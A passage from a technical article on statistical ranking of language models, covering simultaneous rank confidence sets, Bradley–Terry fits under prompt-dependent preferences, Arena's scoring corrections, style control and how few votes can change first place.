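With the usual multiplier of 1.96, all three intervals exclude zero, which suggests the order A, B, C, but the intervals lack simultaneous coverage. If the three items were equally good, at least one interval would exclude zero about 12% of the time.

Simultaneous coverage requires a larger multiplier, which an analyst can find by simulation. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe a version called the parametric bootstrap, which they have implemented in a package for the statistical language R:

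1. Estimate the scores and their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each score and the covariance of each pair.
2. Draw a random error for every score from a normal distribution with that covariance matrix.
3. For every pair, divide the difference between the two errors by its standard error and ignore the sign. Keep the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The multiplier is the value that 95% of the results fall below.

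For A, B and C, the multiplier is about 2.34, and only the interval for A − C now excludes zero. That interval places A above C, so A's rank set is {1, 2} and C's is {2, 3}. B is not separated from either item, so its set is {1, 2, 3}. All three sets contain the true ranks whenever all three intervals contain the true differences, which happens about 95% of the time.

This calculation needs the covariances. The *csranks* package accepts a matrix containing only the variances, which is appropriate when the estimates are independent, as test scores from different countries might be. Bradley–Terry scores aren't independent because they come from shared votes. When the scores sum to zero, an error that raises one score lowers the others, and this effect is strong with only three items. Leaving out the covariances would reduce the standard error of A − B from 0.325 to 0.269. A's lead over B would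 then be 2.58 standard errors, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the votes establish the whole order. With 20 equal items, the same mistake would reduce the standard errors by only 2.5%.

### Near-ties and the bootstrap

Mogstad and colleagues prove that their sets have the stated coverage in large samples however close the true scores are, including when some or all are equal. The proof requires only valid simultaneous intervals for the differences between scores. Coverage is close to 95% when all the items are tied, in which case the sets contain almost every rank. It approaches 100% when the scores are well separated and each set shrinks to a single rank.

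Resampling the ranks directly doesn't have this property. Suppose 100 language models are exactly equal, so they all share rank 1. A model whose estimate falls in the middle would rank between about 9th and 92nd in 95% of bootstrap samples, a range that excludes its true rank. Mogstad and colleagues show that the coverage of such ranges tends to zero as the number of tied items grows. The "range of ranks" in reports on PISA, an international test of school students, came from this kind of bootstrap.

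Mogstad and colleagues' method can still produce confidence sets that are too wide to be useful. They used it to rank US commuting zones by estimates of how well children from poor families do later in life. The sets were small when they ranked only the 50 most populous zones but much less informative when they ranked every zone. A leaderboard with many similar language models has the same difficulty.

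### How much the method matters

Klein and colleagues (2020) construct simultaneous sets differently. They first build a joint region for the scores, with one interval per item, each wide enough that all the intervals contain their true scores at once 95% of the time. They then compare the intervals to obtain the rank sets. The guarantee is valid, but comparing separate intervals again wastes information.

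For 20 items whose scores have independent standard errors of 8 points, a joint region can order two items only when their scores are about 48 points apart. With intervals for differences, 40 points are enough. Mogstad and colleagues prove that Klein and colleagues' joint region never gives smaller sets than their own method when all items have the same variance and sample size, or when there are only two items. More generally, they show that the joint region cannot give smaller sets for all items at once, and in their simulations its sets were usually much larger.

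The rank of one item chosen in advance depends only on its 19 differences with the other items, not on all 190 pairwise differences, so the required gap falls to about 33 points. Gao and colleagues' construction requires a gap of 35 points, only slightly more, and needs no simulation.

Mogstad and colleagues also describe a stepwise method that can make the sets smaller. After establishing one difference, an analyst removes that claim from the simulation and calculates a smaller multiplier for the rest. For A's rank alone, the multiplier for its two differences is about 2.20. A leads C by 3.95 standard errors and B by 2.13, so the first round establishes only that A is better than C. Three possible claims remain: that A is better than B, that B is better than A, and that C is better than A. The multiplier for these three is about 2.10, so the second round also establishes that A is better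 than B, and A's marginal set shrinks from {1, 2} to {1}.

Mogstad and colleagues warn that, after establishing that A is better than C, removing both this claim and its opposite does not, in general, control the risk of getting a direction wrong.

The same steps give C a marginal set of {3}, while B's remains {1, 2, 3}. The sets for A and C each have their own 5% chance of being wrong, so using them together to infer that B is second doesn't carry a 95% guarantee. If we apply the stepwise method to all three ranks at once, the simultaneous sets for A, B and C remain {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3}.

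### Exact sets for small samples

These methods all treat the errors in the scores as normally distributed, which may be a poor approximation when there are few votes. Chetverikov and colleagues describe an alternative for opinion polls in which each respondent chooses one of several parties. Among the respondents who chose either of two parties, the number who chose the first follows a binomial distribution. An exact binomial test can therefore be used to compare the two parties' support, and the resulting rank sets have the stated coverage at any sample size.

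Direct votes between two language models are also binomial if they are independent. If A and C were equally good, A would win at least 24 of 30 votes only 0.07% of the time. If A and B were equally good, A would win at least 20 of 30 votes 4.9% of the time. The three pairs allow six possible claims, because either model in a pair could be better. The poll method uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of these probabilities with 5%/6, the next smallest with 5%/5, and so on until one is too large. It accepts only that A is better than C, so the rank sets are the same as before.

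The binomial test for a pair uses only the votes on that pair. It leaves out the evidence that A's results against C provide about A's lead over B, and it can't order two language models that nobody has compared. Both limitations are serious for a leaderboard on which many pairs have few votes or none.

### Which items belong in the top K

Simultaneous rank sets also show which items are, or might be, in the top K. At the stated confidence level, an item is in the top K if the worst rank in its set is K or better. It might be in the top K if the best rank in its set is K or better. Of our three items, A is therefore in the top two at that confidence level, while B and C might be.

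Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five commuting zones:

| Zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | {1} |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | {2, 3, 4} |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | {2, 3, 4} |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | {2, 3, 4, 5} |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | {4, 5} |

Linton is the only zone certain to be in the top two, but every zone except Albany might be. Jordan's estimate is well below Gordon's, and Jordan remains a candidate mainly because its standard error is five times as large. Similarly, a new language model with few votes could be in the confidence set for the top five just because little is known about it, so being in the set is not evidence of quality.

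Mogstad and colleagues also developed a more direct method, based on the fact that an item is in the top K if fewer than K others are better. It gave smaller confidence sets in their simulations, but it becomes slow for large K because it must check every possible group of K − 1 items.

Liu, Fang and Lu (2021), in *Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems*, developed tests for local properties of a Bradley–Terry ranking, such as whether one item is better than another, and global properties, such as whether an item is in the top K. When they test many items for a place in the top K, they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries among the items that pass. If this rate is controlled at 10% and 20 language models pass, we should expect at most about two of them to be wrong. This guarantee is weaker than simultaneous coverage, which limits the chance of even one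 mistake, but it usually lets more items pass.

These tests are hard to use on a leaderboard because Liu and colleagues' theory requires tens of thousands of votes per compared pair for a list of about 50 language models. Gao and colleagues' method needs far fewer votes, but it gives a rank set for a single item and doesn't test many properties at once.

### Longer lists and choices among several answers

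The theory behind Mogstad and colleagues' bootstrap mainly covers a fixed number of items as the data on each grows, although they note that newer forms of the central limit theorem could extend it to a growing number of items. *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparison* (Fan, Lou, Wang and Yu, 2025) develops a related method for votes. In its model, judges pick the best of several items with probabilities that follow Luce's formula, so pairwise votes under the Bradley–Terry model are a special case.

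Fan and colleagues also start from the largest standardised difference between any two items, but they simulate its distribution with a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap. The error in a score is approximately a sum with one term for each vote. The analyst multiplies each term by a new random number from a standard normal distribution, recalculates the largest difference, and repeats this many times. The analyst doesn't have to refit the model each time, which saves a lot of computing when there are many votes. The simulation gives simultaneous intervals for the differences, and rank sets follow by counting as before.

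The same intervals allow one-sample tests, such as whether a language model is in the top ten. Fan and colleagues have also worked on two-sample tests, which compare an item's rank in two separate sets of votes. These could show whether a language model's rank has changed between two months, or whether it ranks higher on code than on prose.

A simple two-sample test uses only two marginal rank sets. Suppose a language model's 97.5% rank set is {1, 2, 3} on code and {6, 7, 8, 9} on prose. The chance that either set is wrong is at most 5%, so we can be 95% confident that the two ranks differ. If the sets overlap, the ranks could still differ, because comparing two separate sets wastes information.

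### Rank sets without the Bradley–Terry model

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) ranks language models by win rate instead of by Bradley–Terry score. A model's win rate, also called its Borda score, is the probability that people prefer its answer to that of another model chosen uniformly at random. The paper counts a tie as a win for neither model. Win rates are defined whether or not preferences are transitive, so this ranking requires no assumption about how scores produce votes.

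To reduce the cost of human votes, their method also combines a small set of comparisons judged by both people and an AI with a much larger set judged only by the AI. It uses the small set to estimate how far the AI's win rates differ from the human ones, then corrects for that difference.

Suppose people preferred model A in 60% of 500 comparisons, while the AI judge preferred it in 68% of the same comparisons. In the larger set, the judge preferred A in 70%. The judge seems to overstate A's win rate by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%.

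This estimate is accurate on average even if the AI judge is badly biased, but its precision depends on how often the judge agrees with people. With the human votes alone, the standard error of A's win rate is 2.2 percentage points. If the larger set is big enough for its own error to be negligible, the standard error falls to 1.4 points when the judge disagrees with people in 10% of comparisons, but only to 2.0 points at 20% disagreement. Above about 25%, the full correction is noisier than the human votes alone. Chatzi and colleagues therefore give the AI judge's votes an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means using only the human votes.

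The rank sets are derived from a confidence ellipsoid, a region that contains all the true win rates at once with a probability that approaches 95% as the data grow. Two language models have a definite order if the ellipsoid contains no point at which their win rates are equal. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models definitely above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number definitely below it. Whenever the ellipsoid contains the true win rates, every model's rank set contains its true rank.

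An ellipsoid is inefficient for ranking because it protects against errors in every weighted combination of the win rates, while a ranking depends only on differences between pairs. With 20 language models, two win rates must be 5.6 standard errors apart before the ellipsoid separates them. Mogstad and colleagues' simulation would require only about 3.5 if the models had independent errors of equal size. The ellipsoid therefore needs about two and a half times as many votes to resolve the same gap. The simulation could use Chatzi and colleagues' corrected estimates and covariance matrix, since it requires only approximately normal errors.

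Chatzi and colleagues tested rank sets using human votes from Arena and votes from three AI judges (GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4). They found that sets based only on an AI judge's votes were often inconsistent with human preferences, and that sets from the combined method were more likely to contain the human ranking. More votes from an AI judge cannot fix this inconsistency alone, because they only make the estimate of the judge's own ranking more precise.

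Boyeau and colleagues had applied a similar correction to Bradley–Terry scores. Chatzi and colleagues argue that the intervals for those scores were so wide and overlapped so much that any rank sets would have been uninformative. That doesn't necessarily follow, since two scores can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap.

Win rates depend on the opponents, a weakness that Bradley–Terry scores are meant to avoid. Chatzi and colleagues assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared, which is not true of Arena. Even with uniform pairing, adding a language model that loses badly to model A but does well against model B would raise A's win rate and lower B's, and could reverse their order.

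## What a single score means when preferences depend on the prompt

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the difference between two items' scores does not depend on which opponents they have faced. But pooled votes can violate the model even when the votes on each prompt follow it exactly, because an average of logistic curves is generally not logistic. A fit to the pooled votes still produces scores that converge as votes accumulate, but what those scores measure depends on which pairs voters compared and on which prompts.

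### What the fit approaches when the model is wrong

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) studies maximum likelihood estimates when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, the estimate still approaches a limit, which is the setting whose probabilities are closest to the true ones.

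"Closest" has an exact meaning here. If A really beats B with probability p and the fitted model gives q, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the average log-likelihood per vote that we lose by using q instead of p, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. With many pairs, the fit minimises the average of D, weighting each pair by its share of the votes.

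The true probability p is itself an average when preferences depend on the prompt. Write sᵢⱼ(x) for the share of the votes on items i and j that came from prompt x. Then

pᵢⱼ = Σ over prompts x of sᵢⱼ(x) × P(i beats j on x)

With wᵢⱼ for the pair's share of all votes, the limiting scores solve one equation per item:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

These are the usual Bradley–Terry equations with shares in place of counts. If one set of scores were right for every prompt, it would solve the equations for any weights. Otherwise, the solution generally changes with w or s, so two platforms with unlimited votes on the same language models could publish different rankings even if neither made a mistake.

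Misspecification also affects the standard errors. The ordinary formula works out how much votes vary from the fitted probabilities, which are now wrong, and White showed that the standard tests are invalid in this case. The usual repair is the "sandwich" formula:

variance of the scores = H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

H is the ordinary information matrix, and J adds up the squared differences between the actual outcomes and the fitted probabilities. The formula is called a sandwich because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. In large samples, a robust interval based on this formula has the right coverage for White's limit, which may not be the quantity we wanted to estimate.

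A single score may also give no hint that prompts matter. Suppose every vote comes from a fresh random prompt. A's record against B then looks like repeated tosses of one coin whose chance of heads is A's average win rate. We can't tell from the wins and losses alone that A nearly always wins on some prompts and rarely on others.

### Three specialists with equal scores

Suppose prompts come in three equally common types, and the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly within each type. The strengths of language models A, B and C are 9, 3 and 1 on the first type, 1, 9 and 3 on the second, and 3, 1 and 9 on the third.

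| Prompt type | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Third | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| All prompts | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The pooled preferences form a cycle, although no single prompt has one. If voters compare all three pairs equally often, the fit gives the three language models the same score. The equal scores match the models' average win rates, which are all 50%, but they don't show how much choosing a model by prompt type would help. Sending each prompt to the best model for its type would win 72% of the time against always using any one of the three models, counting identical answers as half a win.

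Now suppose the platform never compares A with C. The fitted gap between A and C then depends only on the other two pairs. The fit puts A 23 points above B and B 23 points above C on Arena's scale, so A finishes first and C last, even though C would beat A in most direct votes. The winner depends only on which pair the platform leaves out. B would finish first if the votes between A and B were missing instead, and C would finish first if those between B and C were.

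The mix of prompts can also determine the ranking. If the first type rises to 40% of prompts and the others fall to 30% each, the cycle disappears, and A ranks first and B second.

Bradley's test of fit requires about 290 votes on each of the three pairs for an even chance of detecting this cycle. If only two of the pairs are compared, the comparison graph is a tree, and no test can detect the cycle.

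### Winning more often or winning by more

With only two language models, preferences cannot form a cycle, and the pooled fit reproduces the overall win rate. Even then, the win rate may not be the right summary.

Suppose B wins 60% of the votes on nine tenths of prompts, and A wins 99% on the remaining tenth. B's overall win rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1%, or 54%, so the pooled fit puts B ahead by 29 points. But we could also average the score gaps. A trails by 0.41 on the common prompts and leads by 4.60 on the rare ones, so its average lead is

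0.9 × (−0.41) + 0.1 × 4.60 = +0.09

That is 16 points in A's favour. The average of the prompt-specific scores is a natural target, and Frauen and colleagues use it when they discuss the Bradley–Terry model. The pooled fit approaches a different quantity, and in this example the two put different models ahead.

Either model could reasonably rank first. B is the better choice for a user who wants the preferred answer as often as possible. The average score gives extra weight to lopsided contests, which makes sense if A's answers on the rare prompts are far better. But a 99% win rate shows only that voters almost always agree, which could be because B's answers are useless or because they have a small flaw that everyone notices.

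The average score is also sensitive to small changes in extreme win rates. If A won 95% of the rare prompts instead of 99%, its average lead of 16 points would become a deficit of 12, while B's overall win rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. Going from 95% to 99% is as large a change in log-odds as going from 50% to 84%. With 100 votes on the rare prompts, A would lose about five at a 95% win rate and one at 99%.

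The average lead and the pooled fit can rank two models in the same order but give different gaps between them. If A leads B by 2 on half of the prompts and by 0 on the rest, the average lead is 1, but the pooled fit gives 0.80.

### Equal models that meet a rival on different prompts

The most serious errors arise when voters compare different pairs of models on different prompts. Suppose A and B are equally good on every prompt. Both beat C 80% of the time on code and lose to C 80% of the time on prose. Voters compare A with C only on code and B with C only on prose, with 100 votes for each pair, and never compare A with B.

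Typically, A wins 80% of its votes against C, and B wins 20% of its votes against C. The fit therefore puts A 1.39 log-odds above C and B 1.39 below C. This gives A a lead of 2.77 over B, or 482 Elo points, so the model predicts that A would beat B 94% of the time, although the true rate is 50%.

The 95% interval for this lead runs from about 2.1 to 3.5 with either the ordinary or the robust formula. More votes of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 2.77. No test of fit could detect the problem, because the comparison graph is again a tree.

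Direct votes only partly correct the problem. If we add 100 votes on A against B, split evenly, the fit becomes a compromise between this direct evidence and the indirect evidence through C. It puts A ahead by 0.83, a predicted win rate of 70%, and the robust interval of 0.47 to 1.20 still excludes zero. But the direct votes also complete a loop of comparisons, so Bradley's test can now detect the conflict. Its statistic is about 51, against a threshold of 3.8.

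Giving every pair equal weight would not change this result, since every pair already has 100 votes. We would have to balance the prompts within each pair, which is impossible here because there are no votes on prose to reweight for A and C. Methods that correct for uneven selection, including that of Frauen and colleagues, therefore assume that every pair has some chance of a vote on every kind of prompt.

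### Hidden context and the Borda score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects votes but does not enter the fit. The prompt can be hidden context, as can the voter's identity and the criterion the voter applied. The paper is mainly about training language models from human preferences, where the items compared are answers rather than language models, but the mathematics is the same.

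They prove that the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put the items in the order of their Borda scores, or average win rates. The theorem has four conditions:

- the votes are unlimited;
- every pair is equally likely to be compared;
- each item has its own score, free of any constraint from a formula;
- the order of presentation makes no difference.

A short argument shows why. When all pairs have equal weight, the equation for item i says that its fitted win probabilities against the others add up to the same total as its true ones. Add one half to both sides, for an imaginary even contest between i and itself. The left side becomes f(θᵢ), where

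f(t) = Σ over all items j of 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − θⱼ)))

This function is the same for every item and increases with t, so an item with a higher Borda score, which makes the right side larger, must have a higher fitted score. When comparisons are balanced, Bradley–Terry scores and total wins always give the same order, and the theorem is the unlimited-data version of this fact.

The Borda order can contradict a direct comparison. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, item a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. People always choose the item worth more to them, so a beats both b and c 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. Item a wins every head-to-head contest and has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c). But its Borda score is 60% and b's is 65%, so the Bradley–Terry fit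 ranks b first and predicts that b would beat a 54% of the time.

Item c causes the reversal, since removing it from the list moves a ahead of b. So when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, its scores can depend on the list of opponents, just as win rates do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, recover the average value from the same votes. Suppose a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the others. In a second population, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the others. Votes show which option each person prefers but not how strongly, so they split evenly in both populations, even though b is better than a on average in the first and worse in the second.

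The Borda order matches the order of average values if the hidden context shifts each item's value by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution for every item, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Ordinary noise in people's judgements may roughly fit this assumption, but specialisation does not, because a language model built for code gains on exactly the prompts where others do not.

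The difference matters most when a minority has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university applications. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Poorer students would benefit greatly from hearing about the grants, but each of their votes counts only once, so training on the pooled votes teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out. Borda scores also give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to finish first can help by voting against A's closest rival in every contest. Arena makes this harder by hiding the models' names until after the vote.

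To test the effect on real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used conversations in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one. They trained models to score replies and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness votes scored the harmful reply higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness votes. For a model trained on both sets, with no record of which criterion each rater had used, the figure was 25%.

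They also fitted a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, the reply explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% for the combined votes. A low figure can indicate that something important is missing from the data, even if nobody knows what it is. The problem is easier for a leaderboard because the platform has recorded every prompt, although the pooled fit ignores them.

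### How Arena computes its scores

Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model for its vote-based rankings. It has added several corrections since 2024, most of which change the quantity being estimated as well as the estimates.

To correct for some pairs of models appearing more often than others, Chiang and colleagues divided the weight of each vote by the probability that Arena would show that pair. The scores would then approach the values they would have if votes were spread equally over all pairs. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site adopted an improved version of this reweighting in July 2025. A vote on a common pairing now counts for less than a vote on a rare one.

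Reweighting reduces precision. If one pair has 900 votes and another has 100, the plain average of the two win rates is only about as precise as it would be with 360 votes split evenly between the pairs. Arena reported wider intervals and more ties after the change.

*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out Arena's policies, says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site uses. This is true in a limited sense. If every pair of models has votes and the mix of prompts is the same for all pairs, the weighted fit approaches the scores that votes spread equally over pairs would give. By Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem, the order is then the Borda order for that mix of prompts, before any adjustment for style. But many pairs have no votes, and reweighting cannot make up for that. In the Arena data that Ameli and colleagues studied,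 voters had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs.

The mix of prompts also changes over time. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and in May it started counting the resulting votes. These votes come from longer conversations and more often involve coding or hard prompts. A model that Arena retired before the change has no such votes, while a newer one may have many.

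The earlier example shows how large the error can be. Suppose again that A and B are equally good, and that both beat C 80% of the time on code and 20% on prose. A is compared with C while code makes up 30% of prompts, and B is compared with C after code's share has risen to 45%. A wins 38% of its votes and B wins 47%, so a fit to these votes puts B 64 points ahead of A. Real language models rarely specialize this much, and direct votes between A and B would reduce the error, but even a tenth of this gap spans several places at the top of the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also argues that Arena's practice of retiring models makes its rankings less reliable.

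Arena's filters also affect the mix. Since July 2025 the site has capped the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to find out which language model is answering, and votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. These rules are sensible, and they make the target a filtered version of what visitors type.

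#### Intervals and ranks

In July 2025, Arena switched from bootstrap confidence intervals to ones computed with a formula based on the central limit theorem. The two methods gave nearly the same intervals, and the formula is much faster. Chiang and colleagues had already chosen sandwich intervals over bootstrap ones in 2024, because the sandwich intervals were smaller in large samples.

Arena lists a language model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. If all 1,000 were decisive votes between evenly matched models, and ordinary standard errors applied, the 95% interval would extend about 22 points either way, almost half the gap between first and fiftieth place in May 2026. Arena marks a score as preliminary if the votes came before the model's public release, and removes the mark once enough new votes arrive.

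Arena works out the two ends of each model's rank spread as follows:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when one model's whole score interval is above the other's. Suppose A's interval is 1,500 to 1,510 and B's is 1,480 to 1,495. A new model, D, has few votes and an interval of 1,460 to 1,540. Because D could be above or below either of them, A's rank spread is 1 to 2 and B's is 2 to 3. The spreads overlap at 2, so Arena calls A and B tied.

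#### Boards for kinds of prompts

Arena also publishes separate boards for categories of prompts. In November 2025 it added one for expert-level prompts and eight for fields of work, such as medicine and healthcare or legal and government. Expert prompts are 5.5% of the total, compared with about a third for the older "hard prompts" category. Arena finds that they separate models more sharply. But with 5.5% of the votes, intervals would be about four times as wide, all else being equal, so the gaps between scores have to be much larger to compensate.

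A category leaderboard measures something closer to what a particular user needs. But it still fits one set of scores to a pool of different prompts, and everything in the three examples can happen within a category.

#### Style control

People may prefer an answer partly for its length or layout. LMSYS (2024), the research group in which Arena began, introduced an adjustment for answer length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. It adds terms to the log-odds:

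log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + β × (difference in style)

β contains one coefficient per feature, and the program estimates them together with the scores. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41, and A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that gap. The adjusted gap is 0.16, so A would win 54% of the time if the two wrote in the same style.

Adjusting for style helps identify language models that win by writing more. But the adjusted score describes a hypothetical comparison, because nobody can choose model A's substance in model B's style. Some of the extra length may also be substance, such as a case that the shorter answer missed.

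The coefficients are also averages over prompts. The formula assumes that an extra hundred words help by the same amount whether the user asked for a slogan or a tutorial. Arena found that style has different effects in search than in ordinary chat, and in August 2025 it made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for its search board while studying the difference.

Arena made similar corrections when it began counting votes from converted chats. In those votes, people favoured the answer on the left and language models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. The fit now includes two more terms to account for these effects. The company, then called LMArena, has published the program for all these calculations as Arena-Rank, so outsiders can check them or change the choices behind them.

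### How few votes decide first place

Reweighting and filtering change the influence of many votes at once. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would need to remove to change the top of the ranking.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method uses calculus to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two language models' scores, removes the most influential votes, and refits the ranking model. The refit confirms every reported reversal, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the ranking.

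| Dataset | Judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from the older Chatbot Arena data swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top. In both votes, one of those versions had lost to a much weaker language model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing three votes changed which language models were in the top five.

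The result mostly reflects how close the leaders were. Suppose a language model's votes carry as much information as those of one of the 20 equal items in the earlier example. Removing a loss that had only a 5% chance of happening raises the model's score by about 0.95/475 = 0.002, or a third of a point. Removing two such losses raises it by less than a point, while the standard error is 8 points. If two votes can reverse an order, the leaders were almost certainly tied for practical purposes, and a confidence interval for the gap would have shown it. Basketball results support this explanation, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team, and careless voters can't be the reason there.

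Huang and colleagues also tested ranks based on confidence intervals. In some datasets, these ranks placed one language model alone in first, and removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead. This will happen with any cut-off, since some gaps will barely exceed it.

Their method adds information that confidence intervals don't provide. Suppose A beats B in 51% of a million votes. The lead is 20 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet removing 2% of the votes, all of them wins for A, would erase it. With a billion votes and the same 51% share, the confidence interval would be much narrower, but removing 2% of the votes would still erase the lead. If those votes came mostly from one kind of prompt, a modest change in what visitors ask could do the same.

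MT-bench's rankings were less sensitive. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges may be the reasons. But MT-bench also ranks only six language models, and a short list is likely to have wider gaps between neighbouring models. The comparison can't separate these explanations. On the datasets with both human and AI judges, neither kind of judge produced consistently more sensitive rankings.

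Among other remedies, Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out prompts that do little to separate language models. That would probably make the rankings more stable, but it would also change what they measure. If the top ten models answer most people's everyday prompts equally well, a near-tie is the correct result for those people.

### When an average is what the buyer needs

Pooling can still make sense. A company that must pick one language model for all its staff will use it on a mixture of prompts, so it needs some kind of average over that mixture. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the pooled fit as the special case in which every prompt gets the same scores, and describes it as the best leaderboard on average. The pooled average is useful to the company if it weights prompts as the company's own workload does.

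Arena's overall score weights each kind of prompt by how often its visitors submit it, and that mix may be far from a particular buyer's. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, the database query language, which accounted for only 0.6% of prompts. The overall ranking is therefore almost no guide to how models perform on SQL. A separate SQL leaderboard would need 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes to be stable, which would require collecting about a million votes in total.

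For broader categories, a buyer can reweight the votes. In the earlier example, A wins 70% of the time on code and 40% on everything else, so B is slightly ahead on the public site, where 30% of prompts are code. A software company whose workload is 80% code would give each code vote a weight of 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 and each other vote a weight of 0.2/0.7 = 0.29. This raises A's win rate from 49% to 64%. With 1,000 votes, the standard error rises only from 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points. Reweighting works only if code prompts on the site resemble the company's own.

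Frick and colleagues describe a more general version that starts with estimated scores for every prompt. For each pair of models, the analyst averages the predicted win rates over the buyer's prompts, then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to the averages. If the prompt-specific scores are correct, this gives exactly the pooled scores that unlimited votes on the buyer's prompts would produce. Averaging the scores themselves would give a different answer, as in the example where A wins rarely but by a lot.

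Weighting prompts by how often they come up may not be right, either. A hospital might use a language model mainly for routine letters and only occasionally for questions about drug interactions, but care far more about the answers to those questions. Wang and colleagues warn that a ranking that ignores such differences can lead to a poor choice of model in fields like medicine and law, where mistakes have serious consequences. The hospital can give the critical prompts more weight, but it has to decide how much, because the votes record only which answer people preferred.

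A model's pooled score also depends on which opponents it faced. A buyer choosing between two language models has no reason to care how each does against fifty others, but those results affect both scores. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, b has the highest pooled score even though a wins the direct comparison. If there are enough direct votes between the two models on suitable prompts, the buyer should use those instead of the pooled scores.

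## Scores modelled as a function of prompt features

To rank language models on legal prompts, one can fit the Bradley–Terry model to the votes on those prompts alone, but a narrow category may have very few votes. A contextual model uses all the votes. It replaces each language model's fixed score θ with a function θ(x), where x is a list of numbers that describe the prompt, such as its length in words, or 1 if it asks for code and 0 if not. Most statistical work on features in Bradley–Terry models is about features of the items being compared, here the language models, and those features can't make a ranking depend on the prompt.

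### Features of the items

Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, split each item's score into a part that its features explain and an intrinsic part that they don't:

score of item i = αᵢ + β × zᵢ

For a language model, z could be its size or release date. The coefficient β is the same for every item. Many combinations of α and β give the same scores, so Fan, Hou and Yu require the α's to sum to zero and to be uncorrelated with every feature.

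Each item still has one score, and the features don't change its estimate. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, prove that this model fits the votes exactly as well as the plain Bradley–Terry model. We get the same answer by fitting Bradley–Terry first and then running an ordinary linear regression of the scores on the features. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69, and feature values of 3, 2 and 0. The regression slope is 0.45. The feature accounts for 0.59, 0.15 and −0.74, which leaves intrinsic parts of 0.10, −0.15 and 0.05. Adding the two parts gives back the original scores, so the ranking is the same.

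The split is useful for testing whether a feature helps explain the scores, and for predicting how an item will do after its features change. In simulations with 200 items, Fan, Hou and Yu changed the features after fitting the model. With the most votes, their predicted win probabilities were typically off by 0.7 percentage points, against 7.4 for plain Bradley–Terry. The comparison favours their model because plain Bradley–Terry cannot use the new feature values.

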